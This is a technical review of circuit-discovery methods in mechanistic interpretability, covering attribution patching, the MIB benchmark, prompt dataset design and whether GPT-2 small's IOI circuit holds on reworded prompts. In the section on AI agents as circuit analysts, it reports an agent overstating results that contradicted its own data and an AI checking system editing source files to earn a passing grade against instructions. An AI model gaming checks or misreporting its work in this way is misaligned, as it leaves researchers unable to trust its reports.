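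The right term takes one extra backward pass to compute. For large patches, they split the change into several steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
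| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The five-step correction nearly removes the error on IOI in two of the three models. In Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that a single correction overshoots. Neither correction helps much on factual recall, so a researcher relying on gradients there could still misjudge the most important components.

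Head 4.11 ranks 7th among GPT-2 small's heads on IOI by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. A cutoff at 20 heads would therefore exclude it. The correction to attribution patching raises it to 12th. A better ranking would not catch mistakes about what a head does, however. Zhang and Wang call 4.11 a duplicate-token head, although Wang and colleagues had identified it as a previous-token head.

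### Speeding up path patching

Path patching can be automated without gradients. Andersen and colleagues use a version that adds a head when its effect is a set number of standard deviations above the average, provided the largest effect exceeds a minimum. For IOI in GPT-2 small, it found 21 heads, including 14 of the 15 in their manual circuit. The 21 heads kept 97% of the logit difference, compared with 76% for the manual circuit.

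In automated search, the analyst's discretion lies in setting two thresholds. Across 16 combinations of them, the IOI circuit ranged from 13 to 115 heads and kept between 27% and 114% of the logit difference. Andersen and colleagues chose the smallest circuit that kept at least 75%, a reasonable but discretionary rule.

To save time, the researchers first discard heads that look unimportant. One score, which is quick to compute, combines the size of a head's weights and activations. It tends to discard heads that matter only for a particular task, so a second score uses the difference between activations on the original and counterfactual prompts. The second score can miss previous-token heads, which attend in the same way on both prompts. They keep any head that either score selects and run path patching on those heads.

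This accelerated path patching removed an average of 56% of heads from the search and cut computation by 60% to 93%. For IOI in GPT-2 small, it returned 19 heads, 18 of which were among the 21 in the full search's circuit, but these 19 kept only 82% of the logit difference. The losses were larger in GPT-2 large, where it found 92 of the full search's 193 heads and its circuit kept 68% of the logit difference, compared with 93% for the full search's circuit.

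### Which methods localise best

These studies use different tasks and scores, so their methods are hard to compare. In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested many of the methods, but not ACDC, on the same prompts. The tasks were IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, and the models ranged from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B.

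The benchmark scores a method rather than a single circuit. Each method supplies circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Faithfulness $f$ is 1 when a circuit matches the model's logit difference and 0 when it does no better than a model with everything ablated. One of the two main scores is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1,

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk,$$

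where $C_k$ is the circuit with a proportion $k$ of the edges. Lower is better. The absolute value penalises circuits that exceed the model's score, so a method can't gain by leaving out negative heads. The other score rewards high performance instead. The CMD results for IOI include the following:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
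| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across the tasks and both scores. Exact patching did not always beat its own approximation. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small transformer to contain a known IOI circuit and checked how well each method ranked the true edges above the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.5, exact patching scored 0.28 and the best method scored 0.81. They used fewer prompts for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of its low score. Exact patching also tests each edge alone, so it can't detect edges that matter only in combination.

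Two features of the benchmark affect the rankings. The benchmark replaces everything outside a circuit with counterfactual activations, which favours methods that use the same replacement in their search. It also counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, so a circuit defined by heads, like the original IOI circuit, looks large. The poor scores for circuits defined by nodes therefore don't show that researchers chose the wrong heads.

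### What a person still has to choose

Every method in the table requires someone to first choose prompts and a metric. Mueller and colleagues point out that these choices largely define the task. Seth and colleagues describe writing matched pairs of prompts as the practical bottleneck that has mostly limited circuit discovery to a few standard tasks.

Some newer methods need less preparation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, search for circuits without counterfactual prompts. They compute gradients for several paraphrases of each prompt and look for directions the gradients share. The ten heads they rank highest for IOI in GPT-2 small all belong to the published circuit. Someone still has to supply the paraphrases and the metric.

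In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a single pruning policy on twelve behaviours and applied it without further training to seven others. For the six with published circuits, it recovered 42 of the 44 components that earlier researchers had named. However, the policy's circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges, and GPT-2 small has only 158 nodes. Circuits that large can include many of the right components by chance, which weakens the evidence. Each new behaviour also needed its own prompts and metric, and the policy doesn't show what any component does.

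### AI agents as circuit analysts

Haklay and colleagues tried to automate the explanation as well. They gave an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and 20 prompts for each task. The agent could inspect attention patterns, project activations onto the vocabulary, and patch activations between prompts it wrote. It proposed and tested hypotheses for each component, using about 14 tool calls on average. They then used GPT-5 to judge which published description each explanation matched.

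The agent often agreed with the published roles, though not consistently. Overall, it did no better than the same model did when given a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one pass. But the agent did some of the adaptive work that makes manual analysis valuable. On IOI, it replaced the people with a company and a client to check whether a head's behaviour was specific to names, though the scoring gave no credit for such tests.

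Agreement with published work is also ambiguous, because the model doing the analysis may have been trained on it. When the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without running any experiments, it listed the classes of heads with their numbers. Its name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads exactly matched those of Wang and colleagues, though it added two wrong heads to the duplicate-token class. During the analysis, it never mentioned recognising the task.

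Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent was reasoning or recalling by mixing the experimental results with randomly shuffled versions. An agent that relied only on memory should have done equally well however many shuffled results they added. Accuracy fell sharply once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent was using the evidence. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that the agent relied on memory or that it could still detect the pattern.

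Bai and colleagues describe a worse failure, in which an AI agent asked to replicate the IOI analysis concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis. But the agent's circuit kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, meaning that it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit on average. The researchers suggest that the agent may have remembered the published conclusion.

Their checking system, also built from AI agents, caught this contradiction. It found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers had identified across the 30 projects, and 51 that the reviewers had missed. In early runs, however, it sometimes edited the source files to justify a passing grade, despite instructions not to.

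A fairer test of an AI analyst would use a circuit that nobody has published, so that the agent has no human answer to copy. The weight-swapping test could still assess the agent's groups. On the IOI circuit, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 on that test, well above random groups but below the published groups, which averaged 0.21.

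## What a hand-built prompt dataset leaves out

A circuit analysis can find only what its prompts elicit, whether it is done by a person, an algorithm or an AI agent. The dataset therefore affects the findings, and many of its design choices serve practical needs that have little to do with the behaviour under study.

### Building the IOI prompts

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates, including "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Each template has two versions, in which the opening clause names either the giver or the recipient first. The names, templates and orders alone allow 100 × 99 × 15 × 2 = 297,000 combinations.

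| Choice | Practical reason | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence frames | Matched pairs of prompts with a known right answer | Other ways of saying the same thing |
| Both name orders | A head that always copies the first name can't pass for one that solves the task | Sentences that don't introduce the names as a pair |
| Words of one token each | Every word keeps its position within a template, so averages make sense | Names that the tokenizer splits |
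| A matching set with three unrelated names | A baseline in which no name is repeated | Whatever the two sets have in common |

The number of combinations makes the dataset look more varied than it is. All 15 templates join the two names with "and", make the repeated person the subject of the main clause, and stop after the word "to". Thirteen are about giving something, and the other two end with one person saying something to the other. The standard example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", doesn't quite fit any of the templates, and the closest one begins with "After".

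The one-token rule also ties the dataset to a particular tokenizer. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) describes an IOI experiment on EuroLLM 1.7B Instruct, whose tokenizer splits some of the 100 names, so the researchers had to drop those names. For the greater-than task, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* reports results only for GPT-2 small, because the prompts don't suit Llama-3-8B's tokenizer.

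Researchers may also filter prompts by the model's answer. For IOI and greater-than, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* keeps only prompts that the model completes correctly, so the circuits it finds describe only successes. This matters little for IOI in GPT-2 small, which gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on fewer than 1% of prompts, but it would matter more for a task that a model often fails. For a test of gender bias, the paper instead keeps only prompts on which a stereotype leads the model to the wrong answer.

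### What the two prompts share

A patch reveals only components that behave differently on the two prompts. To see why, we can write a component's output on prompt $x$ as $c + v(x)$, where $c$ is the same for every prompt in both sets and $v(x)$ varies.

1. On the original prompt $x$, the component writes $c + v(x)$.
2. On the counterfactual prompt $x'$, it writes $c + v(x')$.
3. The patch replaces the first with the second, so the input to later components changes by $v(x') - v(x)$. The constant $c$ has cancelled out.
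4. If $v(x') = v(x)$, the measured effect is zero, even if the model would fail without the component.

Mean ablation also preserves $c$, so when Wang and colleagues tested their 26 heads, the other 118 heads in GPT-2 small still supplied their average output for the template. That output could include the information that two people are present, or that a name should come next. The 87% score measures how well the circuit chooses between two names when it still receives that average output.

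The researchers ran into this problem in an early version of the study. They averaged over ordinary IOI prompts, which all repeat a name, and knocking out the induction and duplicate-token heads had little effect. They later averaged over the sentences with three unrelated names instead.

Where the prompts first differ also limits what patching can detect. A transformer processes text from left to right, so every activation before the first changed word is identical in both runs. If the counterfactual changes only the second "John", patching at "went" has no effect. The previous-token heads in the IOI circuit act at "went", so this counterfactual can't reveal their role. Zhang and Nanda used this change in one of their searches, and the resulting list included neither previous-token head.

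Both datasets also leave out prompts that repeat the recipient's name, so no experiment on them could have shown how the S-inhibition heads respond when it is repeated. When Wang and colleagues added such a sentence ("Mary had a good day"), GPT-2 small gave the giver's name a higher probability than the recipient's 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. The S-inhibition heads then attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John".

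### One sentence, two counterfactuals

The earlier experiments on the S-inhibition heads show that two counterfactuals for the same sentence can measure different things. For the Mary-and-John sentence, one counterfactual used new names in the same arrangement, and another swapped the two opening names.

Using new names changes which name is repeated, and swapping the order of the names changes where the repeated name first appeared. Patching the same four heads lowered the logit difference from its starting value of 3.55 by 1.10 with new names and by 4.54 with the swapped order.

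A researcher who saw only the first result might conclude that these heads pass on the identity of the repeated name and account for about a third of the model's preference. One who saw only the second might conclude that they carry a position and control the answer completely. Both measurements are correct, but they show how the heads respond to different changes.

The correct answer to the swapped sentence is still "Mary." Someone who required the counterfactual to have a different answer, which seems a natural requirement, would never have tried this swap and could have missed the position signal.

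Some tasks have no obvious counterfactual. The gender-bias prompts in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* include sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", followed by a question about the pronoun. A researcher could change the pronoun, the professions or the part of the sentence that settles the meaning, and each choice would favour different components. The paper averages over four types of prompt instead of choosing one, which makes the test broader but makes it harder to tell what any one component responds to.

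### Lining up positions

To combine results from many prompts, researchers need to know which positions correspond. The greater-than prompts all share one template, so each position always has the same role. The IOI templates differ in length, and Wang and colleagues aligned only five positions: the recipient's name, the giver's first mention, the word after it, the giver's second mention, and the last word.

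Automated methods often skip alignment by summing each edge's scores over all positions. The invented scores below show two ways this can go wrong.

| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Sum | Largest single effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Summing effects across positions ranks Q first, although it has the smallest effect at any one position. The sum ranks P last because its two large effects cancel. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* measured both problems for IOI in GPT-2 small. Among the top 1% of edges, rankings with and without cancellation disagreed on 17.1%, compared with 3.9% when the same ranking method was applied to different samples of the data. Overcounting edges like Q caused a disagreement of 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for the corresponding baseline.

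The paper's solution is a schema that divides each prompt into labelled spans. For example, "War" and "Black Plague" can both be the subject of a greater-than prompt, even though they differ in length. A researcher adds up the scores within each span, then averages the totals over prompts. Circuits that distinguish positions in this way matched the model's answers with far fewer edges than circuits that don't.

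Labelling the spans of a prompt also introduces assumptions. For the greater-than task, people split the starting year into its first two and last two digits. A language model that wrote a schema without information about GPT-2's behaviour kept all four digits together, and the smallest circuits based on its schema were less faithful than those based on the human one. In Llama-3-8B, machine-written schemas for IOI slightly outperformed the human one, perhaps because people had designed theirs around GPT-2 small. Spans must also appear in the same order in every prompt, so one schema can't cover sentences that put the same roles in a different order.

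Averaging over templates can also hide an edge's effect in individual templates. If an edge has an effect of 5 in one template and none in the other 14, its average is 0.33. An edge that helps in some templates and hurts in others may average zero. The IOI paper suggests that each template may use a slightly different circuit, but its averages couldn't show this.

### The argument for limited generality

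The case against generalising from such datasets has three premises:

1. Researchers choose tasks that look easy to explain.
2. Their templates cover only a small part of the text in which the behaviour occurs.
3. They find the circuit and test it on prompts from the same templates.

A high faithfulness score is evidence about the prompt templates it was measured on. It doesn't show how the model performs the same task on other prompts, or how it handles other tasks.

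Wang and colleagues say they chose IOI partly because a simple algorithm solves it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) call this "streetlight interpretability", a phrase Wang and colleagues had used about their own work. It alludes to someone looking for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Sharkey and colleagues object that such tasks give a misleading impression of how hard it would be to explain an arbitrary behaviour, and note that attempts to do so have been less successful.

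This objection concerns interpretability as a whole and gives no reason to think the IOI circuit itself is wrong. The second and third premises bear more directly on the circuit. Fresh prompts from the same templates contain new combinations of names but reuse the same sentence frames, so a circuit that relies on a quirk of those frames will still pass a test on these prompts. For this reason, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) warns that a circuit found on one dataset may behave differently on others.

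However, the third premise is only partly true of the IOI study. Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit on its own templates, but they also tested some heads on random tokens, where the previous-token and induction heads behaved as expected. These tests are evidence that particular heads keep their roles outside the templates, but not that the heads work together in the same way there.

Wang and colleagues compare narrow case studies to model organisms in biology, which researchers study in detail because they expect some findings to hold more widely. Some evidence supports this comparison. Researchers following up on oddities in the IOI circuit later found self-repair in several model families, and showed that copy suppression explains much of what one negative name mover does in ordinary text.

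The comparison with model organisms works better for kinds of mechanism than for a particular list of heads. Biologists could learn from fruit flies that genes lie on chromosomes, but they couldn't use the fly's genetic map for a mouse. The comparison also doesn't resolve the worry about difficulty, because studying a convenient organism tells biologists little about how hard the inconvenient ones will be.

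### The same task with two heads

Even a complete list of prompts and correct answers wouldn't determine how a model finds the answers. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models only on a symbolic version of IOI. Each input has a start marker, two names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker after which the model must produce the other name. With six possible names, there are 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 inputs.

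A one-layer model with one head fails, giving each of the two names a probability of about one half. With two heads in that layer, the model is always right, even though it has no MLP layers and no later head that could use an earlier head's output.

Adhikari found that the two heads do different jobs. The first attends to both opening names and raises both. The second mostly writes the difference between them, raising the right name and lowering the wrong one. If $r$ and $w$ are the directions for the right and wrong names, the sum is roughly

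$$(r + w) + (r - w) = 2r.$$

The two heads' roles aren't fully separate, because the second head's output also has a component along $r + w$. But this mechanism clearly differs from the one in GPT-2 small, where S-inhibition heads influence where the name movers attend. A third arrangement, with one head in each of two layers, relied mainly on the first head's effect on the second head's queries and keys.

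The tiny models show that several mechanisms can solve a very restricted form of the task. The opening names always stand in the same two places, and training covered all 60 inputs, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model could handle new inputs. Without positional information, accuracy fell to about 70%. Adhikari suggests that GPT-2's circuit may be complicated because the model has to do many other tasks too. That is plausible, but ordinary sentences are also harder than six-token sequences, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

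### Two mechanisms in one circuit

Different mechanisms can also be hidden inside a single circuit. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested this by mixing two unrelated tasks, addition ("10 + 50 =") and entity binding, in one dataset. In the entity-binding task, the prompt puts the key in box D and the rose in box C, and the model has to identify what box D contains.

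They applied EAP-IG, the gradient method described above, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges. The table gives each circuit's faithfulness, where 1 again means that the circuit matches the full model.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
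| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit can do the other task, but the circuit from the mixture can do both. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The search had mostly combined two circuits, which was not apparent from the faithfulness scores.

Such a combination is easier because the circuit is large. Llama-3.1-8B has about a million edges, so the top 5% contains about 50,000. With a tighter limit, the circuit might have performed poorly on one of the tasks. Even so, the experiment invalidates the common inference that a task has a single mechanism because one circuit performs it well.

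A dataset for one task could mix variants that use different circuits, which would be harder to notice than a mixture of addition and boxes. Rai and colleagues also compared variants of the same task, and each variant's circuit worked on the other in only 43 of 136 pairs.

### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts by mechanism before looking for circuits. They compute edge scores for each prompt separately and record which edges account for 99% of the total. They then group prompts with similar sets of edges and run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

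On a GPT-2 small dataset that mixed IOI with repeated sequences, the method formed seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. Circuits from the IOI groups did badly on repeated sequences, and vice versa. Circuits from random groups worked about equally well on both tasks.

The results within a single task were weaker. In seven of the 136 pairs of variants, neither circuit worked on the other variant. Grouping recovered a clear boundary between the circuits in four of these seven, compared with two for random groups. For the remaining pairs, it wasn't consistently better than random. The researchers also had to specify the number of variants, because the method otherwise split the data too finely. Someone with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know that number, so for now the groups are best treated as hypotheses to test.

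### A circuit for one prompt

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) look for the circuit behind the answer to a single prompt instead of averaging over a dataset. This is harder because errors in the edge scores no longer average out. With 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, circuits for single IOI prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while one circuit for the whole dataset recovered about 65%.

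The usual faithfulness ratio also becomes unstable. On one multiple-choice question, the model's score was −0.04 on the original prompt and −0.16 on the counterfactual, and the circuit scored 0.10. Since the first two scores are so close, the ratio came to 2.15. Wu and Barez instead measure the distance from the model's score and cap it:

$$1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{circuit}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{counterfactual}}}\right|,\, 1\right).$$

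The circuit then scores 0, because it is further from the model than the counterfactual is.

One method for finding better circuits scores the edges on the prompt and on nine paraphrases, builds a circuit from each set of scores, and keeps the one that works best on the original prompt. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, circuits with 1.3% of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reached an average score of 0.6. Without paraphrases, reaching that score took 51.7% of the edges.

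Choosing the best of ten circuits on the same prompt used to score it will inflate the score. Wu and Barez therefore checked whether the winning circuits were chosen by chance. For one IOI prompt, they compared the 500-edge circuits from the prompt and its paraphrases with a general IOI circuit. All of these circuits shared 66 edges, far more than chance would produce, though most of each circuit varied. The "paraphrases" were other prompts from the IOI dataset, so the overlap is little evidence of how circuits generalise to new wording.

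A separate test supports the scores. For 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed strong gender bias, the researchers removed gender-related features from the best and worst of ten circuits. The probability gap between "he" and "she" was initially 0.54. It shrank by 0.063 with the best circuits and by 0.011 with the worst. The more faithful circuits were more useful for locating the source of the bias, but removing their gender-related features left most of it in place.

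### Guarantees against small changes

A circuit that changes when a few prompts change is probably fitted to accidents of the sample. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, rule this out with a voting procedure. They delete prompts at random, find a circuit with what is left, and repeat this 1,000 times. An edge enters the final circuit only if it appears in more than a proportion $\tau$ of the runs. If each prompt has probability $p$ of deletion, the decision to include the edge provably stays the same under any

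$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements of prompts, with 99.9% confidence. For $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, this allows one change. Raising $p$ to 0.99 allows 59, but each run then sees only about 1% of the prompts, so the method needs a large dataset.

On the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit kept full accuracy with about 13% of the edges, whereas the circuit found by EAP-IG alone needed 30%. Anani and colleagues argue that the certification procedure removes edges that reflect the dataset rather than the task.

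That is true of edges that depend on a few unusual prompts, but an edge that depends on a feature shared by every prompt will win the vote each time. For instance, all the IOI templates have "and" between the names, so no random selection of them can reveal which edges rely on it. The guarantee allows replacements from outside the templates, but only $r$ of them, which may be too few to change the vote.

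## Whether a circuit holds on reworded prompts

If a circuit captures how a model performs a task, it should still account for the model's answers when the wording changes. Researchers can test this by using the circuit to predict the model's response to new prompts, running the circuit itself on those prompts, or repeating the circuit search on them and comparing the results. These tests lead to different conclusions about the IOI circuit.

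### Repeating the recipient's name

Wang and colleagues ran the first such test themselves, using the extra sentence about the recipient described above. If GPT-2 small finds the recipient by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more errors when "Mary was tired" is added before the sentence about the gift. As a control, they added the same sentences with the giver's name, which the prompt already repeats.

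| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the giver | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the recipient | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that an extra sentence doesn't cause the errors by itself, so the result confirms that GPT-2 small uses repetition to choose between the names, as the circuit suggests. The result is weaker evidence about the particular heads, because any other mechanism that tracked repetition would have produced similar errors. Wang and colleagues also concede that someone could have found such simple examples without knowing the circuit.

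The three-step algorithm, taken literally, fails this test. When both names were repeated, the logit difference fell only about two thirds of the way to zero, and the model still preferred the right name on more than three quarters of the prompts. The algorithm would discard both names and have none left to output, so the difference should have been about zero and the model should have preferred the wrong name about half the time.

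In their introduction, Wang and colleagues describe the task with a different rule, which is to predict the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. A model following that rule would answer "Mary" however often the prompt mentioned her, so it would make no extra errors. An error rate of 23.4% fits neither rule. The two rules always give the same answer on the original templates, so the model's answers there could not distinguish between them.

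### DoubleIO and TripleIO

In 2024, researchers ran the circuit itself on prompts of this kind. They used two formats, DoubleIO and TripleIO, where IO stands for the indirect object. The DoubleIO version of the standard example adds "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so that each name appears twice. TripleIO mentions Mary three times. Simple rules for choosing a name, which all agree on the standard prompt, now give different answers:

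| Format | Mentions of Mary and John | Discard every repeated name | Discard the most frequent name | Discard the subject of the last clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 and 2 | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| DoubleIO | 2 and 2 | No name left | Tie | Mary |
| TripleIO | 3 and 2 | No name left | John | Mary |

GPT-2 small still answers "Mary" on the DoubleIO example, with about 89% confidence. The 26-head circuit did better than the model, although it should do worse here if it carries out the three-step algorithm. Its faithfulness, the ratio of the circuit's preference for the right name to the model's, was 1.285 on DoubleIO and 2.586 on TripleIO.

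The researchers traced this to an effect they named S2 hacking, after S2, the second mention of the subject. It results from how the test removes everything outside the circuit:

1. The original circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John". The test ablates the same heads at every other position.
2. In the intact model, these heads can also act at the second "Mary" and record that her name is a repeat.
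3. In the isolated circuit, the ablation removes that record. The S-inhibition heads, which act at the final "to", can find a full repetition signal only at the second "John".
4. They therefore steer the name movers away from John, as they would on a standard prompt, and the name movers copy "Mary".

The ablation removes the heads that would flag the second "Mary" as a repeat, which in effect leaves the circuit with a task much like the original one. Some trace of the second "Mary" remains, because the test leaves the token embeddings and MLP layers active, but the circuit itself does not handle two repeated names.

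The circuit's logit difference is about 3.10 on standard prompts. When Wang and colleagues mentioned the recipient again, the model's logit difference fell to 1.23. If the circuit's stayed at 3.10, it would be about 2.5 times the model's. A circuit's faithfulness score, which is this ratio, can thus be far above 1 just because the model gets worse and the circuit does not.

### The same imbalance on ordinary prompts

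The circuit also outperforms the model on prompts without extra names. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 standard IOI prompts and found 884 on which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name. They then replaced everything outside the 26-head circuit with averages. The circuit gave the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the other 84.8% of errors, the circuit picked the right name, so it does not explain the model's choice.

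When the researchers used activations from other prompts instead of averages, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors. But it agreed with the model on only 91.2% of the prompts that the model got right, so part of the apparent improvement may come from the circuit making more mistakes in general.

Zhang and colleagues then searched for heads missing from the circuit that would help it reproduce the model's errors. They added 63 combinations of a head and a position and tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong. It reproduced 75.1% of these errors, compared with 14.2% for the original circuit, while its agreement with the model on the other prompts fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Circuits with random additions of the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Shifting the original circuit's output towards the giver's name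 reproduced 20.4%, so the extended circuit's improvement was not merely due to lower confidence in the right answer.

Many of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence, which the three-step algorithm ignores. The added heads retrieve information from the object's position. For the 137 errors that only the extended circuit reproduced, the researchers replaced this information with what the heads would have retrieved if the object had been "snack". The circuit then switched to the right name in 107 cases. When they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed during the replacement, 68 of these corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through heads already in the original circuit.

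In 2022, one of the researchers behind the original circuit had expected something similar. After "gave a bone to", a dog is a plausible recipient, so the model might need extra components to take the object's meaning into account. The new experiment shows that the object matters but doesn't identify which aspect of its meaning is responsible. It also suggests that even changing one noun within the original templates can bring in inputs the circuit leaves out.

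### Three claims about generalisation

The 2024 researchers also searched for circuits from scratch on the new formats and recovered all 26 original heads on both. The DoubleIO circuit had 10 additional edges and the TripleIO circuit had 20, all extra inputs to heads already in the circuit. They concluded from this that the IOI circuit "generalizes surprisingly well".

That conclusion combines three claims: that the model reuses the same heads, that the original circuit remains faithful, and that the description of its algorithm is correct. The results support only the first.

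The evidence that the model reuses the circuit on the new formats is strong, because an unrelated mechanism would be very unlikely to involve all of the same 26 heads. But these formats add only a few words to the old sentence frames, so most of the features that the original search could have relied on, including the "and" between the names, are still there. Broader comparisons of separately extracted circuits disagree about how much wording matters. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that templates change the circuit for a task, while *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording an instruction changes the circuit about as much as resampling the data does.

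The original circuit is not faithful on the new prompts. It exceeds the model's score by 28.5% or 158.6%, which is as much a failure as falling short by the same amount. On the standard prompts, the gap was 13%.

A reasonable defence of the circuit is that Wang and colleagues defined it for particular positions in the sentence, and their prompts had no second "Mary". Anyone who runs the circuit on DoubleIO must decide what the heads should do at this new position. Ablating them there is one choice, and it produces S2 hacking. An analyst could instead read the circuit as a claim that duplicate-token heads act wherever a name is repeated. That version would generalise more naturally and let the circuit detect both repetitions, but it is a broader claim than the one Wang and colleagues tested.

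The algorithm generalises worst, since it gives no answer on either format, yet the model still tends to choose "Mary". S2 hacking explains why the isolated circuit succeeds, but not why the intact model does, because the intact model still has access to the second "Mary". The 10 and 20 extra edges show which heads receive additional information, but they don't by themselves provide a new rule for choosing the name.

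### A repeated name that belongs to a park

An informal experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 suggests where the algorithm goes wrong. The experimenter compared prompts such as "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to" with versions in which the park had a neutral name, such as Cedar Park. The 128 matched pairs of prompts were made from 8 templates and 16 pairs of names.

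If GPT-2 small suppressed every repeated name, repeating the park should have lowered the logit difference about as much as adding a sentence about Mary. It lowered the difference by only 0.23 on average, about a tenth of the 2.32 drop that Wang and colleagues had found. The model preferred the correct name in 95.4% of the control prompts and 94.5% of the prompts that repeated the park, a difference of roughly one prompt.

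The duplicate-token heads detected the repetition. At "Mary" in "Mary Park", they gave between 0.53 and 0.57 of their attention to the first "Mary", whereas at the neutral word they gave it almost none. But the S-inhibition heads mostly continued to attend to the second "John". Two shifted noticeably towards the park's name, and one didn't shift at all.

This suggests that the model suppresses a repeated name only if it detects the repetition and the S-inhibition heads read that signal at the name's position. In Wang and colleagues' test, these heads did attend to the second "Mary", and the model made many more errors. Both results fit a revised account in which the model suppresses whichever repeated name these heads attend to.

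The revised account keeps the heads and most of their roles, but it does not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to one name rather than another. Wang and colleagues could not find out why these heads attend to the second "John". This mattered little on their templates, because John was the only repeated name, but when two names are repeated, the answer depends on which one the heads attend to.

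The forum experiment measured attention and output but didn't patch any heads, so it doesn't show that the difference in attention caused the difference in errors. The two sets of prompts also differ in more than one way, since Mary is a person in "Mary was tired" but part of a place name in "Mary Park", and the surrounding sentences are different. The experimenter reported a p-value of 0.0024 for the small drop, but the pairs share templates and names, so they are not fully independent and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

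The negative name movers shifted towards the park's name much more than the ordinary name movers did, a difference that remained unexplained. A possible reason is copy suppression, in which heads attend to earlier copies of the predicted word. These prompts contain two copies of "Mary" for them to attend to.

### Rewording the greater-than task

The greater-than circuit is a useful comparison because Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) ran it unchanged on several new kinds of prompt. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, they found it on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Seven attention heads carry the start year to the last position, where MLP layers 8 to 11 raise the probability of later years. They scored performance as the total probability of later years minus that of the start year and earlier ones. On the original prompts, the circuit kept 89.5%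 of the model's score.

They then tried other contexts. The examples below use 1732 as the start year or price.

| New prompt | What GPT-2 small predicts | What the original circuit does |
|---|---|---|
| The war "started" in 1732 and "ended" in 17… | A later year, correctly | Keeps 98.8% of the score |
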